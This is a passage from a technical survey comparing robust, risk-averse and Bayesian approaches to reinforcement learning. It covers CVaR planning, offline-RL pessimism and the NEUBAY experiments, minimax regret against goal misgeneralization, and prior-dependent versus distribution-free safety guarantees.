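*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return, so its agent also guards against bad luck within a model. The paper proves that this is equivalent to giving an adversary a single budget of 1/α for raising the probabilities of both bad models and unlucky histories within them. At α = 0.1, for example, an adversary that doubles the probability of a bad model can still raise the probability of an unlucky history in that model fivefold. The paper's algorithm extends BAMCP with an adversary that moves after each of the agent's actions, and it records the remaining budget as part of the state. Unlike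 BAMCP, it has to update the posterior during its simulations, because it needs the transition probabilities to work out which changes the budget allows, and this limits it to simple priors.

This way of tracking the budget comes from a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues that was later found to be flawed. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to a mismatch between the calculation and the resulting policy. In the calculation, the agent's next action depends on the adversary's remaining budget, so the agent would act differently under a different reweighting. The resulting policy has one fixed action for each history, and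 some other reweighting may be worse for it. Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy of this kind can't always be optimal for every starting α, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of risk. Rigter and colleagues measured the returns their policies actually earned, so any overestimate inside the planner doesn't inflate their reported results.

### Learning caution from experience

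The training method that produces Bayes-optimal agents can also produce risk-averse ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues do this by making low-value states more likely during training. They multiply the probability of each next state by exp(bV), where V is the agent's own estimate of that state's value and b is negative, and then rescale the probabilities. This is the same exponential tilt as in the Kullback–Leibler formulation, but applied to chance within a model. With b = −1, the agents mostly chose an urn with a fixed payoff over one with a variable payoff, and with positive b they sought out variability.

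To make agents sensitive to doubt about the model, the researchers start from the idea of taking the minimum over a set of priors, but use an ensemble in place of the set. In their experiments, they trained 20 agents on urns of white, green and red marbles. They then trained a second-level policy to make choices based on those agents' value estimates, adding blue marbles that the agents had never seen. The agents disagreed more when there were more blue marbles. The second-level policy learned to avoid disagreement when blue marbles carried a penalty and to seek it when they carried a reward.

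The test used yellow marbles, which were new to both levels. Policies trained on blue marbles with negative value avoided urns with many yellow ones, and those trained on valuable blue marbles preferred them. The same happened with grey marbles in a grid world, where the cautious agent also collected slightly fewer green marbles, which were known to be valuable.

These agents don't compute a minimum over any stated set of priors, so their caution has no worst-case guarantee. It helps if unfamiliar things in deployment tend to be about as harmful as those in training, which is an assumption about a distribution, much like a prior.

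### One minimum or many?

A cautious agent can choose a complete policy at the start, against one worst prior, or it can recompute the worst case after each observation. The second approach is usually easier to compute, but it may guard against beliefs outside the original set of priors. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) gives the example of a regulator considering a new policy. A study population either gains 2 or loses 2 from the policy, with equal odds. In the regulator's population, the average effect is t in the first case and −t in the second, where t is an unknown number between 1 and 3. Approving the policy whatever the evidence therefore has an expected effect of zero for every t.

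Suppose the regulator first reads a report on the study that is right with probability r, and only then takes the worst t. The worst value is t = 3 after a bad report and t = 1 after a good one. The average of the two worst cases is −(2r − 1), so a more accurate report makes approval look worse. As it can in a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary has used two values of t, although t has only one true value. Lim treats the single minimum at the start as the benchmark, and argues that the repeated minimum is appropriate only for sets in which the effects in the two cases could vary independently.

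### Cautious early, exploratory later

Bayesian-risk MDPs apply a risk measure to the posterior at every step. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile:

> V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ qα[ Σ P(s′)V(s′) ] }.

Here P is a draw of the transition probabilities from the posterior, and qα is the value that the sum in brackets stays at or below in a share α of the draws. A low α penalises actions with uncertain results and a high α rewards them. After n observations of an action, the size of this adjustment is about

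> zα σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and zα is −1.28 at α = 0.1, 0 at α = 0.5 and 1.28 at α = 0.9. The caution therefore fades as data accumulate, even if α stays the same.

A quantile, unlike CVaR, ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. In the trap version at p = 0.7, the 0.31-quantile of the return from trying is 10, even though the agent loses everything 30% of the time. The CVaR at the same level is about 0.3. So a low quantile protects against moderately likely errors in the model but not necessarily against rare disasters.

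The equation also holds the posterior fixed, so the agent never counts on learning anything. At α = 0.5 it behaves almost as if it were planning in the average MDP. Song and colleagues therefore raise α as learning proceeds. In the kth planning period, they use

> α = the larger of 1 − δ ρ ln(2k)/√k and a chosen floor,

where ρ is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state, relative to the average for all states and actions, and δ sets how strong the early caution is. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, an action with an average number of tries has α = 0.2 in the tenth period, 0.47 in the hundredth and 0.90 in the ten-thousandth. In the hundredth period, an action tried a tenth as often as average already has α = 0.95.

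The Bayesian regret of this algorithm grows roughly as √T over T steps and includes a term proportional to δ for the regret caused by the early caution. Song and colleagues tested the algorithm over 100 runs in each environment. One environment was a chain of states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. With ten states, agents with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. The adaptive agent reached the far end more often than posterior sampling and had lower regret. It also had lower regret in a grid with a shortcut that led to a sticky hole 70% or 90% of the time, where posterior sampling sometimes sampled a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3.

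In the grid, the agent could eventually get out of the hole. If it couldn't, the rising schedule would be dangerous, because it makes the agent increasingly optimistic about whatever it has avoided. Starting cautiously and exploring later also isn't right for every problem. In the reversible two-machine example, the agent learns nothing while it stays safe, and information is most valuable in the first round. Delaying exploration makes sense when safe actions also produce evidence about the risky ones.

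### Choosing ε or α

The designer often doesn't need an exact figure. It may be enough to compute the level at which the decision changes, as with the 0.565 and 0.143 above, and ask whether an error that large is plausible.

Data can help answer that question. Suppose the 70% in the trap version was estimated by inspecting machines. With 50 machines, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. Some of those values are below the 60% threshold, so the agent should stay safe if it wants protection over the whole interval. With 100 machines, the interval is about 61% to 79%, all above the threshold, so the agent should try. Designers can also build Γ directly from partial knowledge. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines it by bounds on averages or probabilities, such as that between 20% and 50% of machines are good.

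Under the cap, the prior may understate any probability by a factor of at most 1/α. If only one MDP is ever true and the prior gives it 1%, α must be at most 0.01 to cover it. Covering every MDP on the list this way requires an α no higher than the smallest prior weight, which amounts to the full worst case. Intermediate values of α make sense only if there is a real distribution and the prior is a rough estimate of it.

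A level applied at each step also has a different meaning from one applied to the whole return. Song and colleagues show how to convert between them to get a lower bound that the policy's value exceeds with a given posterior probability. For a probability of 90% in a problem with 16 states, their formula requires a quantile of about 0.7% at each step, not 10%.

### What protection costs if the prior was right

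The agent gives up nothing if protection leaves its policy unchanged. Otherwise, it gives up 0.78 in the reversible version at p = 0.3 and 1 in the trap version at p = 0.7.

For contamination there is a general limit. The protected policy scores at least as high as the Bayes-optimal policy on the contaminated objective. Rearranging that inequality gives

> loss in expected return ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × gain in worst-case return.

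At ε = 0.05, the worst-case return rises by at least 19 units for each unit of expected return the agent gives up. CVaR guarantees no such minimum gain, because it puts no weight on the better outcomes. The expected return is α times the average of the worst α share of outcomes plus 1 − α times the average of the rest, and maximizing CVaR only ensures that the first average doesn't fall. If returns lie between 0 and H, the loss in expected return can therefore approach (1 − α)H, or 80% of the range at α = 0.2.

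Rigter and colleagues measured this loss directly by drawing the true MDP from the agent's prior in each of 2,000 episodes. In a betting game, the agent started with 10 units and could bet six times at unknown odds that were probably favourable. In a driving task, it chose a route without knowing how fast each type of road was.

| Task | Planner | Average return | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
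| Betting | BAMCP (expected return) | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Betting | Risk-averse, α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Betting | Risk-averse, α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| Driving | BAMCP (expected return) | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Driving | Risk-averse, α = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Driving | Risk-averse, α = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

Part of this loss in average return comes from protecting against bad luck within a model, so protecting only against a wrong prior might sacrifice less. In the betting game at α = 0.2, the agent's average return fell by 12.5, while its return in the worst fifth of games rose by about 3, which is only about two standard errors. At α = 0.03 it almost never bet. Under the prior, the odds are against the agent in about 7% of games, which is more than enough to fill the worst 3% of outcomes. In the driving task, the same setting lowered the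 average return by 20.6 and raised the return on the worst 3% of trips by 18.

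## Which approach does better in experiments?

Neither approach does better in every experiment. Most of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more before deployment. Most offline methods are pessimistic about actions that the data don't cover. An agent that instead maximises its average return over an ensemble of models can match them when the data are poor or varied, but it usually does worse when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

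### Why most offline methods are pessimistic

An offline agent has to estimate the value of actions that don't appear in its data. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse), and the agent can't check it by trying the action during training.

One remedy is to consider only actions that appear in the data. Ni and colleagues show that this is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. In its uncertainty set, an unseen action may give any reward and leads to a state the agent can never leave. In the worst case the agent receives the lowest possible reward forever, so with a lowest reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, it values every unseen action at −100.

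A milder remedy is to train several models and reduce each simulated reward where they disagree:

> penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement between the models.

The designer sets λ. The method is a soft form of robustness because it approximates planning against an adversary that can alter the model but incurs a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original.

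### A machine missing from the data

The simplest case against pessimism comes from an experiment by Ni and colleagues with two slot machines. They trained agents, with and without a penalty, on data from 1,000 pulls of one machine, which paid out half the time. They then tested the agents for 100 pulls at a time, with the unseen machine set to pay out 1%, 30%, 55%, 70% or 99% of the time.

With a large enough penalty, the agent always played the familiar machine and earned about 0.5 per pull. Without a penalty, it tried the unseen machine and then settled on whichever seemed better. This earned slightly less when the unseen machine was worse and much more when it was better.

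The unseen machine's payout rate averages 51% over the five tests, hardly more than the familiar machine's, so the gain comes from being able to switch. An agent that knew in advance which machine was better would average about 0.65 per pull. The test resembles the reversible two-machine example, since a bad pull loses little reward and the agent can switch back. If the unseen machine could have been a trap, the penalised agent might have done better.

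Ni and colleagues also explain the advantage in theory, using what they call coverage ratios. For a policy π and a model m,

> coverage ratio = m's average squared error where π goes / m's average squared error on the data.

The error is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth. The robust ratio is the highest ratio for any model in the uncertainty set. The Bayesian ratio averages the numerator and the denominator over the posterior before dividing, so it is never higher than the robust ratio if both use the same models.

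Suppose one model has a squared error of 0.01 everywhere, and another has no error on the data but a squared error of 0.25 where the policy goes. The robust ratio is infinite because the second model's error on the data is zero. If the posterior gives the models weights of 90% and 10%, the Bayesian ratio is 0.034/0.009, or about 3.8. But a lower ratio doesn't always mean better models. If the first model's squared error fell to 0.0001 everywhere, the Bayesian ratio would rise to about 279.

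The theorem states that for some datasets and posteriors, there is a positive probability that the Bayes-optimal policy beats the robust one in the true environment by a margin proportional to

> √(robust ratio) − √(Bayesian ratio).

The Bayesian ratio here is the higher of two ratios, one for the Bayes-optimal policy and one for the best policy in the true environment. The proof constructs a two-machine problem in which the data rarely include the better machine. It shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are, and it assumes that the posterior gives the true model some weight.

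### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues built on this principle, applies it to simulated robots:

1. Train 128 neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and keep the 100 that predict held-out data best.
2. Pick a moment in a recorded episode, along with the history up to that point, and draw one of the networks.
3. Simulate the policy's future in that network until the episode ends or the 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
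4. Train the policy, which has a memory, on a mixture of recorded and simulated experience, and return to step 2.

Long simulations guard against overrated actions without a penalty for disagreement, because they rely less on the final estimate of later rewards. After H steps, any error in that estimate is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps but only 8% after 256.

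Earlier methods usually simulated between 1 and 20 steps, because model errors build up. In most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. They could run this long partly because a normalisation step inside each network limits how far a single prediction can move the state. Without it, the predicted states in one task diverged after about ten steps.

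NEUBAY still has some pessimism, because it keeps ten estimates of each action's value and uses the lower of two chosen at random as a training target. Ni and colleagues regard this as an ordinary correction for overestimation and found that it played a secondary role.

### Results on 33 datasets

The NEUBAY experiments cover 33 datasets from four groups of tasks. The locomotion tasks involve running or hopping robots. In the Adroit tasks, a robotic arm manipulates objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

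| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY's average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

All four of these competing methods are pessimistic. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best competing method that also learns a model. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant.

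The gap between the methods varies widely across datasets. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY's average is lower than the best rival's only because of one dataset, hopper-medium, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the rival scored 107.7. On the other 11 datasets, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and the rival averaged 81.4. NEUBAY's results also varied more between training runs. On hopper-random, it averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5.

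NEUBAY's performance varied clearly with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as those recorded from a random policy, and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, which often mix behaviour from policies of different skill. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

This fits the two-machine test. Staying close to the recorded behaviour sacrifices more reward when that behaviour is poor than when it is good. Narrow data also make the ensemble less trustworthy, because they contain little information about other behaviour, and the networks may all be wrong about it in the same way.

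### Adding a penalty and removing parts

Ni and colleagues isolated the effect of pessimism by adding a penalty to NEUBAY and changing nothing else. They also removed or weakened other parts, one at a time. The averages below leave out three Adroit datasets and two AntMaze datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
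| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| Shorter simulations | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

On average, a small penalty made almost no difference to scores on D4RL locomotion and lowered them elsewhere, while a large penalty lowered them everywhere. Heavy penalties significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets. However, the penalised versions used settings that Ni and colleagues had tuned for the unpenalised version, so the comparison somewhat favours the unpenalised version.

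On a few datasets, a penalty raised the score a great deal, from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium, from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random and from 20.8 to 35.9 on one of the Adroit datasets. Each dataset needed a different λ. Adding the right penalty on just the two hopper datasets would have raised NEUBAY's average on D4RL locomotion to 86.4, above the best rival's 83.6, but a designer would have to know the results to choose those penalties.

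Removing memory from NEUBAY's policy hurt performance severely in AntMaze and somewhat on D4RL locomotion and Adroit. On NeoRL locomotion, the policy did slightly better without memory, so NEUBAY's scores there can't depend much on adapting during the test.

Simulation length had the largest effect on both sets of locomotion tasks. When each simulation stopped as soon as disagreement exceeded the level that 90% of the data stay below (last row), scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, because the agent badly overestimated the value of its actions. Abandoning pessimism therefore works only if something else controls this overestimation.

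### Do these benchmarks test the theorem?

NEUBAY doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem that no policy has a higher expected return than the Bayes-optimal one, because it replaces the posterior with 100 equally weighted networks and finds its policy by approximate training. Its wins and losses against pessimistic methods are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem.

Each benchmark dataset also comes from one fixed environment, whereas the theorem is about average return over environments drawn from the posterior. Even an exact Bayes-optimal policy could therefore lose to a cautious one on these benchmarks. A direct test of the theorem would draw many true environments from the agent's own prior, as Rigter and colleagues did with their betting and driving tasks.

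The benchmarks can show how well the Bayesian objective works with an imperfect posterior. With a correct posterior and exact planning, a penalty can't raise the expected return, so the gain of more than 50 points on hopper-medium suggests that the networks, or the value estimates trained on them, greatly overrated some unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues suggest that limits in modelling the posterior may explain the weak results on narrow data, and they advise bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

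Ni and colleagues tested finished policies in the true environment to choose two settings for each dataset, the learning rate and the share of recorded data in training. This is common practice, and the rival methods do the same, so it needn't bias the comparison much. But a designer who had only the dataset couldn't run these tests, and might choose worse settings and get much lower scores.

In all these comparisons, the policy is fixed once training ends. In a later position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism does more harm when the policy will keep learning after deployment. If offline training gives an unfamiliar action almost no probability, later training may take a long time to reveal that the action is good.

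### A single choice with the correct posterior

In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh study an agent that uses a fixed dataset to choose once among several machines, with no chance to learn afterwards. They measure regret by sampling from the agent's own posterior, so the posterior is correct by construction.

The usual pessimistic rule picks the machine with the highest lower confidence bound,

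> posterior mean − β × posterior standard deviation.

The greedy rule sets β to zero and picks the option with the highest posterior mean, which gives the lowest average regret for a single choice. The researchers gave pessimism an easier test by measuring high-confidence regret instead, such as the level that regret has only a 10% chance of exceeding.

Pessimism can do worse even by this measure. Suppose one machine is certain to pay 0, and four others have independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 2, all five machines have a lower confidence bound of 0, so a pessimistic agent may choose the first. Its regret is then the value of the best of the other four, which has a 10% chance of exceeding 3.94. If the agent instead picks one of those four at random, its regret has a 10% chance of exceeding 2.45.

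Under the pessimistic rule, the agent considers only how bad an uncertain machine might be. Regret also depends on how good the machine might be, and an agent that avoids uncertain machines gives up the chance of finding a good one. If the designer instead wants a return that the agent is nearly certain to get, a lower confidence bound is still the right tool, according to the paper.

In simulations with up to 100 machines, the greedy rule had much lower high-confidence regret than an established pessimistic algorithm. That algorithm is very cautious, and with five independent machines and a 10% error tolerance, it subtracts about 7.6 standard deviations from each mean. But the researchers found no value of β, the number of standard deviations subtracted, that did better than the greedy rule. Their own algorithm, which minimises bounds on high-confidence regret, did better still, partly by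 choosing at random among several machines. This is consistent with the greedy rule's optimality, which applies only to average regret.

### Methods that combine the two approaches

Several recent offline methods are presented as Bayesian but are also cautious in some way. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce PSPO in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. The method simulates experience from an ensemble without penalising disagreement. They report better results than leading rivals on standard benchmarks and describe the method as free of pessimism.

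PSPO nevertheless charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy μ. If Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, the best policy under this charge chooses each action with a probability proportional to

> μ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where α sets the strength of the charge. An action that μ never takes keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it might be. PSPO's main objective also draws a new model at every simulated step, which is equivalent to planning in the average MDP and gives the agent no reason to explore.

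PSPO also weights models differently from an ordinary posterior. It gives more weight to models whose predictions are consistent with the agent's current value estimates, whereas Bayes' rule gives more weight to models that predict the data well. If an action's estimated value is too high, PSPO could therefore favour models that also overestimate it.

PhyB, the method in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), makes the opposite adjustment. It draws a set of models, keeps the k that predict the lowest future value, and weights each of these in proportion to exp(−predicted value/λ). If the remaining models predict 8, 9 and 10 and λ is 1, the weighted average is 8.4, compared with 9 under equal weights. A Kullback–Leibler adversary applies the same exponential tilt. PhyB recomputes the weights for each state and action, so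 the model with the most weight can change at every step.

PhyB too reports state-of-the-art results. Since both methods change several things at once, their overall scores can't settle whether averaging or pessimism is better.

A policy trained cautiously can also use Bayesian adaptation later. In *Reflect-then-Plan*, Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a policy from an existing offline method, usually a pessimistic one. During deployment, their system updates a belief about the environment from recent experience. It simulates action sequences suggested by the policy, averages their predicted returns over the belief and favours the sequences with the highest averages. They report that this consistently improved the original policies, including when data were scarce or the environment had changed.

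### When revealing situations are rare in training

Experiments in offline learning have mostly compared average return with worst-case return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead compares average return with worst-case regret, for an agent that can train in many simulated environments. Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

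In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a policy of going to the corner earns almost as much reward as a policy of going to the cheese. The two policies behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes are revealing. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the highest possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the highest may produce this mouse. If every maze in deployment is revealing, the same mouse's average return can be up to 1 below the highest possible.

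Training on worst-case regret prevents this. An adversary picks the mazes where the policy has the most regret, so it would pick revealing ones. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a policy can have zero regret in every maze. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret therefore loses at most 0.01 in any maze, whatever the deployment distribution.

Average-return training fails here only if training is inexact and the training distribution also differs from deployment. The second condition amounts to a misspecified prior. An exact optimiser would go to the cheese in every maze that has positive probability in training, however rare. If revealing mazes made up 1% of deployment, as they do in training, the corner policy would lower average return by at most 0.01.

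Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each policy on 256 revealing mazes. One method trained on mazes drawn at random. Two others, PLR and ACCEL, kept a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those. ACCEL also created new mazes by making small edits to the ones it had kept.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, random training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%, and some succeeded when it was lower. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and "go to the dish" was the wrong goal. Random training succeeded there once the cheese was off the dish in about 1% of the mazes. Much longer training made it slightly more reliable, as one would expect if inexact optimisation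 is part of the problem.

Random training worked once revealing mazes were common enough, so a designer who knew which mazes were revealing could include more of them. An adversary helps when the designer doesn't know, because it can find those mazes itself. A least favourable prior would help in the same way.

Using regret rather than return matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy trained on worst-case return can also learn the wrong goal if some mazes offer little return to any policy, the weakness noted earlier.

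Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible return. When the researchers computed that return exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%. Otherwise, the methods estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in the same maze.

This estimate failed in the third task, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good habit. The revealing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, where the agent rarely earned a high return by chance. Its best past return was therefore too low, so its estimated regret was small and the adversary failed to select these mazes. In this task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training.

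The adversary is also limited by the mazes it can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL learned the right goal even though the original training distribution contained no revealing mazes.

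## How does a safety guarantee that relies on the prior differ from one that does not?

An experiment shows how a policy performed in the environments tested. Before deploying a system, a designer may want a more general guarantee, such as an upper limit on its failure rate or a lower limit on its return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error the designer accepts, often 5%. But "95%" can describe two different guarantees, and a limit that meets one may almost never hold by the standard of the other.

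### Two meanings of 95%

Let D be the data and L(D) a lower limit on the return of a policy π, computed from D. A prior-dependent guarantee has the form

> Pr[ U(π, μ) ≥ L(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ, with μ drawn from the prior and D drawn from μ.

A distribution-free guarantee has the form

> Pr[ U(π, μ) ≥ L(D) | μ ] ≥ 1 − δ for every μ, with only D random.

If a policy has at least a 95% probability of staying within a safety limit in every environment, its average probability of doing so is also at least 95% under any prior. The reverse isn't true, because the average can be that high even if the policy nearly always breaks the limit in some environments.

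Bayesian methods usually provide more than the average in the first formula, because they choose L(D) so that the guarantee holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ given the particular data the designer has. The environment is then random and the data are fixed, as *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) explains, whereas in a distribution-free guarantee the data are random and the environment is fixed.

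### One hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability r, and it has completed 100 independent trials without a failure. The exact distribution-free 95% upper limit on r is the value at which 100 trials without a failure would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 2.95%.

Another designer starts with a Beta(1, 999) prior, with counts of one failure and 999 successes, so the expected failure rate is 0.1%. After the 100 trials, the posterior is Beta(1, 1099). The probability that the failure rate exceeds r is then (1 − r)¹⁰⁹⁹, which equals 5% at r = 0.27%. This limit is less than a tenth of the other designer's, although both saw the same trials. It is exactly the distribution-free limit for 1,099 clean trials, so the prior lowers the limit as much as 999 more successful trials would have.

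The Bayesian limit rises to 0.43% after one failure, 0.95% after five and 1.07% after six. If the true rate is 1%, the limit is therefore at least that high only when six or more of the 100 trials fail, which happens about 0.05% of the time. The table shows how often each limit is at least as high as the true rate.

| True failure rate | Distribution-free limit | Bayesian limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
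| 0.3% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 9% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 95.2% | almost 0% |

Averaged over failure rates drawn from the Beta(1, 999) prior, the Bayesian limit still covers the true rate 95% of the time. It always covers rates below 0.27%, which make up about 93.4% of draws, and covers the other 6.6% only about a quarter of the time. Rates of 1% or more occur about once in 23,000 draws, so the average hardly changes even if the limit fails for nearly all of them.

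More data would correct the prior only slowly. After 10,000 trials instead of 100, the Bayesian limit would cover a true rate of 1% about 77% of the time.

The distribution-free guarantee has its own weakness, because it does not cover systems selected by their test results. Suppose a company tests many systems, all with a failure rate of 3%, and deploys only those that pass 100 trials without a failure. About 4.8% of them pass, and for every one of these the limit of 2.95% is too low. The guarantee still holds, but only over all the systems tested, including the 95.2% that failed at least once. A posterior from a correct prior needs no correction for this kind of selection, for the same reason that it avoids the optimizer's curse.

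### The percentile criterion

In the example the system was already fixed. A designer who is still choosing a policy can look for the one with the best guarantee. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied objectives of this kind, now known as percentile criteria. With β as the posterior, the usual form is

> choose π and y to maximise y, subject to Pr[ U(π, μ) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ for μ drawn from β.

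The number y is the return that the policy achieves with probability at least 1 − δ. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) points out that y is the worst-case return when δ = 0 and the median when δ = 0.5. The paper also stresses that y is useful in practice, because if it is too low, the designer can collect more data or try another approach before deploying anything.

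In the two-machine example with δ = 5%, the criterion favours trying the unknown machine only if the probability p of the good world is at least 0.95. This threshold is the same in the reversible and trap versions, whereas the Bayes-optimal thresholds are 0.13 and 0.6 respectively. If the bad world is more likely than 5%, trying has a lower guaranteed return than staying safe, however large the loss, because the criterion depends only on a quantile.

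Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. With general uncertainty about the transition probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, so most later methods maximise a lower bound on y instead. Like the method of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, they solve a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound is the worst-case return over that set.

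### Sets from concentration inequalities and from posteriors

The distribution-free way to build such a set uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states whose total variation distance from the observed frequencies is at most

> √( log(SA · 2^S / δ) / (2n) ),

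where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of observations of that action in that state. The factor 2^S appears because total variation distance compares probabilities for every possible group of next states, and there are 2^S such groups. The inequality has to hold for all of them at once, for each of the SA combinations of state and action.

With five states, two actions, 100 observations of each action in each state and δ = 5%, the distance is 0.21. With only four observations of each, it exceeds 1, so the set contains every possible distribution. Russel and Petrik note that the total amount of data must grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the sets equally small.

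The Bayesian alternative is a credible region, a set with a high posterior probability. The designer draws many models from the posterior, centres the set on their average and widens it until only a share δ/(SA) of the draws lie outside. An informative prior can make this set much smaller. But *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example showing that the set can still be larger than it needs to be.

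An action has three possible outcomes, which pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior has counts of 10, 10 and 1, and the designer accepts a 20% risk of error. Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the first two outcomes. This doesn't affect the return, because they pay the same, but the credible region has to be wide enough to cover it. An adversary choosing the worst distribution in that region can raise the third outcome's probability from about 5% to 18%, which lowers the guaranteed return to 0.025. Under the posterior, there is only about a 2% chance that the third outcome is that likely. A 20% risk only requires guarding against a probability of up to 7.7% for the third outcome, which guarantees a return of about 0.15.

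### Why the set need not contain the truth

A guarantee based on a credible region holds for every policy and every assignment of values to the next states. Russel and Petrik realised that a Bayesian guarantee needs to hold only for the policy the designer uses and the values the robust calculation assigns to the states.

Let v be those values. For each state and action, the posterior gives a distribution over the average value of the next state, Σ P(s′)v(s′). The worst case over the uncertainty set only has to be at or below the δ/(SA) quantile of that distribution for every state and action. The robust value is then a lower bound on the true return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. In the three-outcome example, the set could contain just one model that gives the third outcome a probability of 7.7%. The guarantee would hold even though the posterior probability that this exact model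 is true is zero.

The difficulty is that the values depend on the set and the set depends on the values. The algorithm, called RSVF, handles this by trial and error:

1. Start with a guess at the values of the states and put it on a list.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest set that gives a valid limit for every entry on the list.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets to get new values.
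4. Stop if the sets also give valid limits for the new values. Otherwise add those values to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never stop, so the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

RSVF can't provide a distribution-free guarantee because it treats the data as fixed. The values v are then fixed numbers, and the designer can find the quantile for them. In a distribution-free guarantee, the data are random, so v is random too and depends on the same sampling errors the guarantee has to cover. The set must therefore be valid for every v that the data might produce.

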